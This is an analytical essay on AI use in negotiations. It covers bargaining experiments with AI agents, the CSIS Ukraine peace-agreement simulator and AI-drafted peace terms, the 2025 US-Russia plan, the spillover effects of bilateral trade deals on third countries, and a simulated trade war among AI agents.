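The players in the chip game never knew when they were dealing with AI. Zhu and colleagues warn that the benefits might disappear if players did know, because they might become suspicious or bargain more defensively.

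Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured how people treat a counterpart they believe to be AI. They recruited 2,234 participants in the United States, who played in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a division, with or without the third. The points lost value every second, so everyone had a reason to settle quickly. All the players were human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI. Players saw their opponents' labels but never learned their own.

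In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.73 per round, about 18% less than the £0.88 earned by players labelled human. The AI-labelled players were part of 83.5% of final agreements, compared with 88.2% for the others. Being left out of agreements explains less than half of the gap in earnings, because AI-labelled players also received less when they were included, even in agreements that all three players accepted. The gap began with the opening offers, in which human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. AI-labelled players, who did not know their own labels, also offered less to the opponent labelled AI.

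The most discouraging result for a state thinking of adopting AI before its neighbours is that the gap was £0.22 in groups with one AI-labelled player and £0.12 in groups with two. If the same held for states, a lone adopter would lose the most from being seen to use AI, and would lose less as others followed. Godazgar and colleagues also told half the groups that the AI players might be acting on behalf of people, which is closer to how a government would use an AI delegate. This barely changed the gap, although the experiment could not quite rule out a modest difference. The gap also did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

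These experiments involved one-off groups of strangers dividing small sums, and the players labelled as AI were actually people. A real AI delegate might bargain better and recover some of the loss. In the chip game, people who used the delegate gained about 12% more than people in the earlier games, but their use of it was hidden. This gain and the loss come from different games, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other, but they are close enough in size that it is unclear whether a visible delegate would help its user at all. A private adviser avoids most of this problem because the other side does not need to know about it.

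### Stronger and weaker agents in the same market

Once AI is common, states are likely to differ more in how good their AI is than in whether they have it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) tested the effect of unequal AI by having the company's employees trade their own belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 employees and gave each a budget of $100. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. For a week, their AI agents then posted offers and haggled on the company's messaging platform without consulting them.

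The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees answered a survey about all four markets before learning which one was real. They then exchanged their goods according to one of the all-Opus markets, in which the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The comparisons between strong and weak agents also use the other three markets, whose deals never took effect.

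When Anthropic compared sales of the same items, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less than a buyer with Haiku. These differences are substantial, since the median price was $12. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when both sides had Opus. That $5.55 gap is more than twice the $2.45 that Opus saved a buyer on the same items, so some of it probably reflects which items were sold.

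The employees with weaker agents did not seem to notice that they got worse deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals at 4.06 on average, and those with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. People may have cared more about getting the item they wanted than about a few dollars, but the result suggests that the losing side can be satisfied with an unequal deal.

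A government would have even less evidence of such a difference. Anthropic could see it because it sold the same goods several times with different agents, whereas two states negotiate a particular treaty once. A ministry could similarly simulate its next negotiation several times with different models on each side. The simulation would be only as accurate as the ministry's guesses about what the other government wants, but it might reveal a large difference between the models.

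### Creating value and shifting it

In Project Deal, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Suppose the bicycle was worth $30 to the seller and $80 to the buyer. Either sale then created $50 of value. At $38, the seller received $8 of this and the buyer $42. At $65, the seller received $35 and the buyer $15. The stronger agent moved $27 from the buyer to the seller without adding to the joint gains, so its effect would count for zero in a sum of gains across pairs.

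Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. These extra deals might have created value for both sides, if Opus found buyers for things that would otherwise have gone unsold. But Opus may instead have reached popular items before other people's Haiku agents did, in which case the deals merely went to different people. Anthropic's estimate cannot separate these effects because it compares users within the mixed markets. Separating them would require comparing the total value of all deals in markets with more and fewer strong agents.

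When price is the only thing to negotiate, a better agent can create value only by closing a deal that would otherwise have failed. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that ran the chip game, had AI agents negotiate the prices of cars, electronics and houses. More capable models generally got better prices as both buyers and sellers. Against the weakest buyer, the discount from the retail price varied by up to 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling, while against the weakest seller it varied by only 2.6 points depending on which model was buying. Hard bargaining also destroyed some value by preventing sales. GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but completed so few sales that it earned less in total than GPT-4.1, which balanced its price against the chance of a sale. The most accommodating sellers also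 earned less, because they closed many deals at thin margins.

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which one AI agent sold goods to another. The two had to agree on the quantity, which determined how much profit there was to share, and the payment, which divided it. Only the buyer knew how strong demand for the goods was. The strongest models captured 98.9% of the largest possible joint profit, compared with 91.0% for the weakest group of models. The weakest group also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest models never did. In this setting better AI created value, partly by avoiding obvious mistakes that a trained diplomat would be unlikely to make.

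A model's capability poorly predicted how much of the value it received. When the same model played both sides, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for those of the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba's most capable model was the worst seller against other companies' models, keeping only 27% of the profit. Among models from the same company, the more capable one usually took more, as in Project Deal. A ministry choosing between companies could not rely on general rankings of the models, since a model that finds excellent deals may also give away most of their value.

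Some instructions also affected outcomes. In Project Deal, employees who told their agents to bargain aggressively got no measurable advantage from it. Liang and Xu varied how costly each agent understood delay to be, and both sides knew these figures. This explained far more of the variation in how the two sides divided the profit than the models' capability did. The cost of delay can differ greatly between states, since a government facing an election or a currency crisis needs an agreement sooner than its partner does. An AI delegate with accurate instructions would have the same weakness in the talks.

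### What a state gains by adopting alone

A government's reasons for adopting AI also depend on whether the AI creates value or shifts it. Suppose A and B would each gain 5 units from a treaty negotiated without AI, and an AI tool costs a government 1 unit. One kind of tool only shifts value. It moves 2 units from the other side to the side that has it, and if both sides have one, the tools cancel out. Another kind only creates value. It adds 4 units, which A and B share equally, and a second tool adds nothing.

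| Who adopts | Tool shifts value: A's gain | Tool shifts value: B's gain | Tool creates value: A's gain | Tool creates value: B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only A | 6 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Both | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

A gains 1 unit by adopting either kind of tool alone, so it could not tell from its own results which kind it had. The two kinds affect B very differently. If the tool shifts value, B loses 2 units and can recover 1 of them by adopting the tool too. Each government does better by adopting, whatever the other does, but if both adopt, both end up worse off than at the start. Each further pair that does the same adds to the total loss.

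When a tool creates value, one government's adoption is enough to produce the whole gain. If A adopts it, B does better than A because B shares the benefit without paying. In the chip game, people who did not use the delegate also gained slightly more than those who did, though selection may explain the difference. Each government would prefer the other to pay for the tool, but this is unlikely to stop a government that expects a real improvement, since an AI adviser probably costs little compared with the value of most treaties.

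Real tools will probably both create value and shift it between the parties, and a government that suspects its partner has the better tool may refuse AI-assisted negotiation altogether. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026), which discusses AI agents acting for people online, describes two remedies that supporters of such agents have proposed, and warns that a solution will not come easily. One is a credential system that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. Among states, this would rule out AI-assisted deals between many rich and poor countries, so fewer pairs could gain. The other is a basic service that gives everyone a competent agent. An international organisation could offer one to foreign ministries that cannot afford their own, and every pair could still take part.

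## AI tools in the negotiations over the war in Ukraine

In the experiments described so far, the researchers chose who would negotiate. Governments have to decide that themselves, and a deal that suits two of them may depend on others who are not in the talks. The talks to end Russia's war in Ukraine are a useful case because an American institute has built AI tools for them, a Russian envoy has described drafting agreements with AI, and American and Russian envoys at one point worked out terms largely between themselves.

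### A simulator with four parties

*Strategic Headwinds* is a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. It includes an online simulator that lets anyone assemble a peace agreement between Russia and Ukraine and see how the main parties would probably react.

The CSIS team used AI to help analyse peace proposals published since January 2024 and identified 20 possible terms. The list in the *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* includes Ukraine renouncing NATO membership, Russia keeping all the territory it occupied as of 2025, and the use of frozen Russian assets to rebuild Ukraine. The team then surveyed policy specialists and people close to the negotiations. For Ukraine, Russia, the United States, and Europe (the EU and the UK together), these experts scored each term from 0 to 10 on how well it serves the party's interests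 and, separately, on how willing the party would be to compromise on it. The team also estimated the lowest satisfaction each party would tolerate before leaving the talks, based on what it could expect without a deal.

A user picks terms for a draft. The simulator marks whether each party would support, oppose or negotiate each term, and a chart compares each party's satisfaction with its minimum. If a party's satisfaction is below its minimum, the user can have the simulator highlight terms that might improve the draft.

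The draft with the highest total score may not be one that every party would accept. Suppose each party needs a score of at least 4. A draft that scores 8 for Russia, 7 for the United States and 3 each for Ukraine and Europe totals 21, but Ukraine and Europe would reject it. A draft that scores 5 for everyone totals only 20, but all four would accept it. Four parties form six pairs, and a draft that pleases one pair can fail because either of the other two parties rejects it.

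*The Economist* described a more ambitious system in April 2025. According to a summary of its account by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, the user enters priorities, and a model trained on expert data, media analysis and 374 peace agreements writes a draft and estimates how acceptable its terms would be to each side. In the online version, the user instead chooses from the 20 ready-made terms. CSIS reported separately in February 2025 on its work on drafts written by a language model.

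### Drafts that needed a diplomat

CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* describes that work. The researchers gave a language model the texts of 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks over Ukraine. (The figure of 374 appeared two months later, so the collection may have grown.) Before answering a question, the system looked up relevant passages in these documents, which makes a model less likely to invent facts. The researchers first asked what past agreements had in common, then asked what might obstruct a deal over Ukraine, and finally requested three drafts of increasing ambition.

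The least ambitious draft contained a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal, with no security guarantees for Ukraine and no international monitoring. The middle one added a buffer zone, monitors and a non-aggression pact, in return for Ukrainian neutrality. In the most ambitious one, Russia withdrew from all disputed territory and signed a mutual defence pact with Ukraine. When the researchers asked for a version closer to Ukraine's interests, the new draft omitted the defence pact, but it had Ukraine remain non-aligned while keeping the option of joining NATO.

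All three drafts assumed that Russia would withdraw its troops, although according to the report Russia had hardened its demands. The model had learned what peace agreements usually contain, but not what these two governments would realistically sign. The CSIS researchers conclude that AI can help analysts generate alternatives but needs current information and expert checking. They also conclude that its drafts were vague about how anyone would monitor or verify the terms.

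The simulator avoids some of these mistakes because its scores come from people. But the scores can be no better than the experts' guesses about limits that each government has good reason to hide. CSIS's account of its method does not describe testing the scores against what governments later accepted or refused, or name any delegation that has used the tool.

The choice of model could also affect the advice, and a ministry that consulted only one would not see the differences. According to KIOS's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, a 2025 NPR report, the same CSIS laboratory put tens of thousands of questions about crises and deterrence to eight AI models. GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of scenarios, while other models did so in up to 45%. The models also tended to recommend tougher policies to an imagined American, British or French diplomat than to a Russian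 or Chinese one.

### What foreign ministries use, and who checks it

Most other documented uses are more modest. The NPR report mentions speech-writing and other routine work in foreign ministries, and British work on using AI to plan negotiation scenarios. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, built a "second brain" with the open-source software NanoClaw. Mint describes it as a searchable database of transcripts, speeches and other material, much of it his own. It helps him recall what he and others have said, and he did not need another government's agreement to start using it.

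In Libya, the United Nations consulted members of the public outside the negotiations through Remesh, a platform on which a large group answers questions at the same time and AI helps sort the answers. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) describes finding out what the public thinks as one of the problems such tools address for peace negotiators. A mediator who knows which terms the public would reject can avoid a settlement that leaders sign and then cannot carry out.

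*AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, who worried mainly about trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The paper recommends a small pilot of a scenario simulator under the mediator's control, and evaluations designed for mediation.

Few public evaluations of AI on foreign policy exist. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts of papers on AI and its governance published since 2018, and found 12 such evaluations. Five covered real-world matters such as military decisions or territorial disputes, and seven used substitutes such as the board game Diplomacy. The search could have missed papers whose abstracts do not mention foreign policy, and governments may have run secret tests.

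Pozniak and Sania give several reasons why such tests are difficult. Negotiators can propose almost anything, so multiple-choice answers leave out much of their work. Because governments hide their preferences, nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. Governments also want several things at once, such as security, money and survival in office, and disagree about what would count as success.

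The two researchers therefore propose testing AI on narrow tasks within a ministry's work and comparing the results with what its staff achieve without AI. For the CSIS simulator, this could mean checking whether it describes each party's position completely and shows where the experts were unsure. That could be done now. Finding out whether its recommended terms would produce a lasting peace would take years, and even then nobody could observe what would have happened under other terms.

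### An adviser for one side

On 27 November 2026, Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy and head of the country's sovereign wealth fund, told a conference in Moscow that AI helps people prepare for negotiations. TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks* quotes him describing how a user could ask an AI system what a diplomatic agreement might look like, then ask how it could "better reflect Russia's stance". Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* reports that he also said people must check the results every time and that leaving everything to AI would be dangerous.

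Dmitriev has been one of Russia's main contacts with the United States over Ukraine. He did not say whether he had used AI to prepare for those talks, as Defence24 and Gândul, a Romanian news outlet, pointed out. UNIAN (2026), citing the Telegram channel Astra, reported that he does use AI for negotiations, but the remarks it quotes only describe what AI can do.

Dmitriev was describing an AI adviser. Suppose A and B could sign either of two drafts, one that gives each of them 5 units and another that gives A 7 and B 1. A mediator looking for the largest joint gain would propose the equal draft, while an adviser asked to make the agreement better reflect A's position would recommend the unequal one. Such an adviser could still increase the joint gains if it found a concern of A's that B could satisfy with little loss, but the question Dmitriev suggested is not about the other side's concerns.

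The CSIS researchers had done much the same for Ukraine when they asked their model for a more favourable draft. If both governments use AI this way, part of the effect may cancel out, as it does with tools that only shift value from one side to the other. The measured effects of AI mediators are therefore a poor guide to what happens when each side has its own adviser.

### A plan drafted by two governments

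A year before his speech, Dmitriev helped draft a 28-point peace plan. *Secret U.S.-Russia talks led to plan that blindsided Ukraine* (Drozdiak, Nardelli and Parker, 2025) reconstructs the plan's origins from conversations with people familiar with the matter and does not mention any use of AI. The plan is relevant because it shows what can happen when two capable parties agree on terms that depend on others.

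Dmitriev spent 24 to 26 October 2025 in Miami with Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, and other members of Trump's team. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2025), the first report on the plan, that Russia felt its position was "really being heard". The plan required Ukraine to give up large areas of land, reduce its army and never join NATO, and would have restored economic ties between Russia and the United States.

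Accounts differ on who drafted the plan and what part Ukraine had in it. The White House said the plan included input from both Ukrainians and Russians, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Axios reported that Witkoff had discussed it with Ukraine's national security adviser shortly before the news broke. But Drozdiak and colleagues found that the main negotiations had excluded Ukraine, its allies and even some senior American officials. Two senators said Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had told them the plan was a Russian proposal. Rubio later wrote that the United States was its author.

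The plan leaked on 20 November, and the United States pressed Ukraine to accept it within a week. President Zelenskyy warned that his country could lose either its dignity or a key ally (Tadeo, Euronews, 2025). On 22 November, the leaders of 12 countries, including Canada and Japan, and the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission called the plan a basis for further work. In their *Leaders' statement on Ukraine*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), they objected to changing borders by force and to limits on Ukraine's army that would leave the country open to attack. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that great powers could not end a war over the heads of the countries affected (Novaya Gazeta Europe, 2025). Ukraine and its European allies wanted the fighting to stop along the current front line before any talks about territory. They also wanted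 a guarantee modelled on NATO's mutual defence clause. Trump then said that the plan was not his final offer.

### Were the outsiders unaffected?

The gains of separate agreements add up exactly only if states outside each agreement neither gain nor lose from it. Ukraine had little part in drafting the plan, but it was not strictly an outsider because the plan could not take effect without its consent. The European states were also outside the drafting, although parts of the plan depended on them.

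| Part of the plan | Who would have to agree |
|---|---|
| Restored economic ties between the United States and Russia | The United States and Russia |
| Ukraine gives up land and reduces its army | Ukraine |
| Ukraine never joins NATO | Ukraine and NATO's members |
| Terms concerning the European Union | The EU's members |

The two governments that drafted the plan could have carried out only the first row by themselves. Even doing that during the war might have affected Ukraine, because a stronger economy could have helped Russia fight for longer.

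Whether Ukraine would have gained from the whole plan depends on the alternative. The leaders who objected compared it with a just and lasting peace. A commentary published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025) compared it with continued war and shrinking American support, and argued that despite its flaws the plan would have given Ukraine a remarkable strategic outcome. Continued war is also the right baseline for measuring joint gains, but the commentary's conclusion depends on a forecast of how that war would go. A comparison published by CSIS (2025) found several terms more favourable to Russia than those in the draft the two countries had discussed in Istanbul in 2022. This comparison shows how Russia's bargaining position had changed, but not whether Ukraine would have been better off refusing. Either way, the plan had large effects on states that had little or no part in writing it, so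 the condition fails. Pozniak and Sania note that failed mediation between two states can also affect others, with refugees and economic costs reaching countries far from the dispute.

The plan also provided a rough check on the CSIS scores. In CSIS's *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan compared the plan with their earlier expert survey. The survey put Ukraine's satisfaction with limits on its army close to zero, and the leaders objected to the same limits in their statement. But most observers of the war could have predicted that objection. Jensen and Atalan also thought Russia was very likely to accept the initial terms, whereas according to the Carnegie commentary, Russia might refuse them because they were so good for Ukraine.

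They also repeated the survey with a language model in place of the experts. Its answers matched theirs in rating territory, the army limits and an amnesty for war crimes as likely to make the plan fail, but were much more negative about lifting sanctions and returning Russia's frozen assets. The overlap is weaker support for the experts' judgments than it seems, because the model probably learned about the war partly from articles by the same kind of expert.

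Russia and Ukraine also do not meet the condition that two parties can enforce their deal alone. Jensen and Atalan argue that peace deals usually collapse because neither side can be sure that the other will not use the pause to prepare another attack, and they point to Russia's record of breaking earlier agreements. Ukraine therefore wants guarantees from other states to deter Russia. According to the Lithuanian report *Derybose dėl Ukrainos saugumo* (tv3.lt), Rubio said in 2026 that Ukraine would get only guarantees that Russia approved, because the mechanism would not work otherwise.

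### The talks at the end of 2026

Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026, after a nine-month gap. Earlier rounds had focused on a ceasefire and stalled over Russia's demand that Ukraine withdraw its army from the Donbas. The November round dealt more with security after the war. European officials travelled to Abu Dhabi, but Russia did not want them in the negotiations, so the Ukrainians briefed them separately, according to Global Times' *Russia, US and Ukraine resume trilateral talks in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

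That arrangement may be changing. On 30 November, the American envoy Jared Kushner reported progress towards a shared vision of Ukraine's security after talks with the Ukrainian side. Officials from the European Commission and European Council were in Ukraine for related discussions. According to the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua's report on these talks, *Кушнер заявив про наближення до спільного бачення суверенної і безпечної України* (2026), Europe is expected to join the next round for the first time. Putin has said he is willing to receive European delegates. But Russia wants to hear the positions of France, Germany and Britain before admitting them, according to the Russian outlet Vestnik Kavkaza's *Россия и Запад на пороге нового раунда переговоров по Украине?*, which also quotes Rubio as saying the talks have not yet produced results. The Kremlin hopes for another round before the end of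 the year, but Sputnik's *Russia Expects Trilateral Russia-US-Ukraine Talks to Resume Before Year-End* (2026) reported that the parties had not agreed on a date.

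## Bilateral trade deals and the countries left out of them

The peace plan for Ukraine affected countries that had little part in writing it, but nobody could say how much each would gain or lose. The effects of trade deals are easier to measure because governments record tariffs and shipments. Economists can use those records to estimate how a deal between two countries affects others. Their estimates suggest that the total gains from trade deals rarely equal the sum of what each pair would expect from its own deal.

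### Trade created and trade diverted

In 1950, the economist Jacob Viner pointed out that a tariff cut between two countries can both create and divert trade. It creates trade when imports from the partner replace more expensive goods made at home, and diverts trade when they replace cheaper goods from a third country, which still faces the tariff.

Suppose country A charges a $3 tariff on every bolt of cloth and every pair of shoes it imports. Country C sells cloth for $10 a bolt and country B sells it for $12, so A buys all its 100 bolts from C at $13 each, including the tariff. C makes no shoes. A's own shoemakers charge $14 a pair and B's shoes would cost $15 with the tariff, so A buys its 120 pairs at home.

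A then removes the tariff on goods from B alone. B's shoes now cost $12, so A saves $2 on each pair, or $240 in total, if its shoemakers find other work that pays as well. This is trade creation. B's cloth also costs $12, a dollar less than C's with the tariff, so A switches to B. Shoppers save $100 on cloth, but A's treasury loses the $300 it used to collect. A as a whole is $200 worse off on cloth, because it now pays foreign sellers $12 a bolt instead of $10.

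A still comes out $40 ahead. Suppose B's workers earn $10 more from each of the two goods than they would in other jobs, while C's weavers have to take work that pays them $80 less in total. The weavers could have cut their price by up to 80 cents a bolt, but that would not have matched B's price. A and B together gain $60 and C loses $80, so the three countries together lose $20.

| | A removes the tariff for B only | A removes the tariff for everyone |
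|---|---|---|
| A | +$40 | +$240 |
| B | +$20 | +$10 |
| C | −$80 | 0 |
| Total | −$20 | +$250 |

The result depends on how much trade the deal creates and how much it diverts. If A bought 200 pairs of shoes instead of 120, the same deal would produce a total gain of at least $140, although C would still lose $80.

Trade statistics do not separate the two effects. Baier and Bergstrand (2007), in *Do Free Trade Agreements Actually Increase Members' International Trade?*, estimated that an agreement roughly doubles trade between two members after ten years, but some of the extra trade may replace imports from cheaper suppliers. In the example, trade between A and B rises from nothing to $2,640, and $1,200 of that is cloth that A used to buy elsewhere for $1,000.

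### A tariff cut for one is a tariff cut for all

The right-hand column of the table shows what happens under the most-favoured-nation rule, which requires a country that lowers a tariff for one member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to lower it for every member. The rule dates from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. *The United States power based bargaining and the WTO* (2022) describes it as one of two pillars that restrain powerful countries. The other is reciprocity, under which countries seek a balance of concessions. The most-favoured-nation rule has exceptions, notably for free-trade areas whose members remove tariffs on most of their trade with each other.

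In the example, A would gain most by removing the tariff for everyone, even without a treaty. Governments are usually reluctant because they want something in return. A large importer can also profit from its own tariffs, since foreign sellers may lower their prices to keep its business. When it cuts a tariff, those prices rise again, and part of the benefit goes to the sellers. This is a change in the importer's terms of trade, the prices it receives for its exports relative to those it pays for its imports.

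Under the rule, a deal between A and B helps C instead of harming it, because C keeps its sales and may even get a better price. But C gets this without conceding anything, so it would rather let B do the bargaining, and B will offer A less for a tariff cut that it has to share with C. GATT negotiators reduced this problem by having each country bargain over a product with its largest supplier, which had the most to gain from a lower tariff.

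### What the rule is worth

*Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2021) estimates whether the rule does more good than harm. It models the world economy using trade data for 1990, with six large economies and five regions covering everyone else, and simulates the tariff bargaining of the Uruguay Round, the GATT negotiations of 1986 to 1994.

In the simulation, seven pairs drawn from the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Australia bargain at the same time over industrial tariffs. Each pair seeks the best deal it can get, taking the other pairs' deals as given, and divides the gains according to the two sides' bargaining power. Canada and the five regions do not bargain. The governments care only about national income, so the model leaves out lobbying and domestic politics.

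With the rule in force, every economy gained and world income rose by 0.06%. The gain was small partly because earlier rounds had already cut many tariffs, but the best possible tariffs would have raised world income by 0.34%, so the bargaining achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. Canada and the five regions received about 35% of the gains without negotiating anything.

Bagwell and his co-authors then dropped the rule and let each pair cut tariffs only on each other's goods. Countries stopped waiting for others to bargain, but they cut tariffs too far. Trade-weighted average tariffs fell by 130%, compared with about 20% under the rule. A fall of more than 100% means that governments were subsidising imports from their partners. Governments seldom do that openly, but they could achieve something similar by relaxing other restrictions for a favoured partner. World income ended up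 0.02% lower than if nobody had negotiated.

The spillovers explain the difference. Under the rule, if the United States cuts the tariffs it negotiates with the EU by enough to lose 1 unit itself, the EU gains 0.59 units and the other economies gain 0.98. Without the rule, the same US loss gives the EU 0.76 units, and the other economies lose 0.44. Segal's theory of contracts predicts both mistakes, because it holds that parties sign too much when their deals hurt outsiders and too little when their deals help them.

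Bagwell and colleagues also used the simulation to test whether the gains add up. They calculated what each pair's deal would be worth if no other pair signed one, and compared the sum with the result when all seven pairs bargained. The table shows the changes in income without the most-favoured-nation rule.

| Economy | Sum of its own deals, each valued alone | All deals together |
|---|---|---|
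| United States | 0.00% | −0.13% |
| EU | +0.10% | +0.06% |
| Japan | +0.27% | +0.32% |
| South Korea | +0.59% | +0.27% |
| Australia | +0.08% | −1.69% |
| World (sum of all seven deals) | +0.03% | −0.02% |

Australia would expect a small gain from its own two deals but has by far the largest loss. A deal between the United States and Japan would by itself cost Australia 0.39% of its income, and one between the EU and Japan would cost it 0.24%. Canada, which signs no deals, loses 0.49%. The table's figure for South Korea is less certain than it appears, because another table in the same paper lists the country's final gain as 0.15%.

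Under the rule, the sum is slightly too low instead of too high. The gains from the seven deals, each valued alone, add up to 0.05%, compared with 0.06% when all the pairs bargain. The United States and Japan would not have found any tariff cuts that benefited both if they had bargained alone. Their deal became worthwhile only because other pairs were also cutting tariffs, so it is a mild case of a benefit that depends on others taking part.

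The estimates of each country's bargaining power are imprecise, but the main result does not depend on them. When all countries in the model had equal power, world income rose by 0.06% with the rule and fell by 0.07% without it. The model is probably more reliable about the direction of the spillovers than about the effects on any one country. Real governments might also avoid an exclusive deal if they expected their neighbours to respond with deals of their own, a possibility that governments in the model do not consider.

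### Washington's deals, one country at a time

Since 2025, the United States has bargained much as the simulated countries did without the rule. On 2 April that year, President Trump announced tariffs on nearly all trading partners, then gave each country 90 days to make a deal. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*, only two preliminary deals were ready by the deadline, but he lowered many rates anyway. In return for a cut in its rate from 32% to 19%, Indonesia agreed to remove 99% of its tariff barriers on industrial and agricultural goods. Japan's rate fell from 24% to 15%, and the country promised to invest $550 billion in American industries. According to the Policy Center for the New South, most countries made deals instead of retaliating.

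The value of such a deal depends on what it is compared with. Indonesia does better with a 19% tariff than with a 32% one, but the United States had chosen the 32% rate itself. According to Chatham House, the average American tariff rose from 2.4% at the start of 2025 to 16% by February 2026. The British MP Liam Byrne welcomed his country's deal but said that Britain was now trading on worse terms than in the past. When one side can use a threat to set what the other faces without a deal, a larger threat makes every deal look more valuable. Adding up such gains across many countries could produce a large total even if world trade had fallen.

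The value of a deal also depends on what other countries get. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled that the law Trump had used did not allow him to impose tariffs. He replaced them with a temporary 10% tariff on almost every country under another law. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that countries with new deals got no general exemption. Indonesia, which had signed its full agreement the day before the ruling, now faced the same 10% as countries that had conceded nothing. The Philippines' rate fell from 19% to 10%, then rose to 12.5% in July, when the United States imposed new tariffs over forced labour. The United States and the Philippines announced another deal in November, but *Trump says US, Philippines sealed 'biggest' trade deal* (2026) reported few details.

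The next round of tariffs shows more clearly how countries depend on other countries' deals. On 25 November 2026, the American trade office, USTR (2026), announced that the manufacturing policies of 14 economies burden American commerce, and proposed tariffs on all of them. Hunton's *USTR's New Proposed Section 301 Tariffs Effectively Recreate IEEPA Tariffs* compares the proposed rates with those the court had struck down. Cambodia, which has a deal, would face tariffs of up to 18%. Vietnam, which has not finalised one, would face up to 35%, or 20% if it signs, according to Crowell & Moring's *USTR Proposes New Section 301 Tariffs On 14 Economies* (2026). No tariffs would take effect before a public hearing that opens on 25 January 2027, and many products are exempt.

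Suppose both countries sell the same shirt for $10 and the full new tariffs apply. An American importer would pay $11.80 for the Cambodian shirt and $13.50 for the Vietnamese one. If Vietnam signs a deal, its shirt would cost $12.00, and Cambodia's advantage would shrink from $1.70 to 20 cents. Cambodia would lose much of what it gained by signing first, even though its own deal had not changed. Vietnam's deal would still lower prices for American shoppers, so Cambodia's loss would not make that deal bad overall.

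Something similar may happen with toys. American imports of Chinese toys fell from $14.4 billion in 2024 to $9.8 billion in 2025 as tariffs rose, according to the Financial Express' *US, China agree to lower tariffs on $60 billion in goods*. In September 2026, the two countries agreed to lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, including toys, but had not yet put the cuts into effect. Any country whose toymakers took over part of that market could lose its share, although buyers would be returning to a supplier that is probably cheaper.

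Some harm to outsiders is deliberate. Many of the American deals ask the partner to mirror American trade measures against third countries, or to exclude certain countries from government contracts. The US-China Business Council's *Third-Country Agreements on Reciprocal Trade Aim to Counter China* reports that some provisions give Washington broad power to penalise partners for dealings with China that Washington considers a threat. Other harm may be a side effect. Thailand agreed in November to remove all its tariffs on American exports, including ethanol and poultry, according to Mint's *Thailand to Scrap All US Import Tariffs*. If it keeps its tariffs on ethanol and poultry from other countries, producers there may lose sales to American competitors even if the American goods are no cheaper before tariffs.

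The total effect on third countries remains unclear. The Policy Center for the New South argues that countries have abandoned the principle of non-discrimination, and that many have responded by strengthening their trade ties with each other, which creates some trade and diverts some. American tariff rates have changed so often since April 2025 that it is hard to tell which change caused a given shift in trade. The losses in the Uruguay Round simulation are a poor guide to the size of the effect, because the simulated countries were cutting tariffs that were already low, while the United States first raised its tariffs and then lowered some of them.

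### AI agents in a simulated trade war

*TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates five years of trade among six imaginary countries with different industries and needs, using AI agents as negotiators. Once a year, any two countries can bargain in ordinary language over tariffs and the share of a product that one will buy from the other. The simulation then checks whether the terms are feasible, moves the goods and updates each country's economy every quarter. A country's score combines its growth, unemployment, inflation and trade balance with how well it met its import and export targets.

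As in the chip game, deals affect outsiders. When a country promises one supplier a larger share of its market, the others get less. Suppose three suppliers hold 40%, 40% and 20% of a market, and the smallest negotiates an increase to 30%. The other two fall to 35% each, though neither took part in the talks. Exporters can also promise more than they can produce, in which case the simulation rations the goods among their customers.

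Kong and colleagues compared five kinds of agent. One chose moves at random, one followed fixed rules, and three used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The simplest of the three only reasoned step by step. The second could also look up earlier talks in the same game. The third, the researchers' own agent, TACTIC, also kept notes on its opponents and reviewed how its deals had turned out.

| Agent | Agreement rate | Economic score (out of 100) |
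|---|---|---|
| Random | 15% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 46.9 |
| AI reasoning step by step | 75% | 57.1 |
| AI with memory of the game | 80% | 60.2 |
| TACTIC | 85% | 68.8 |

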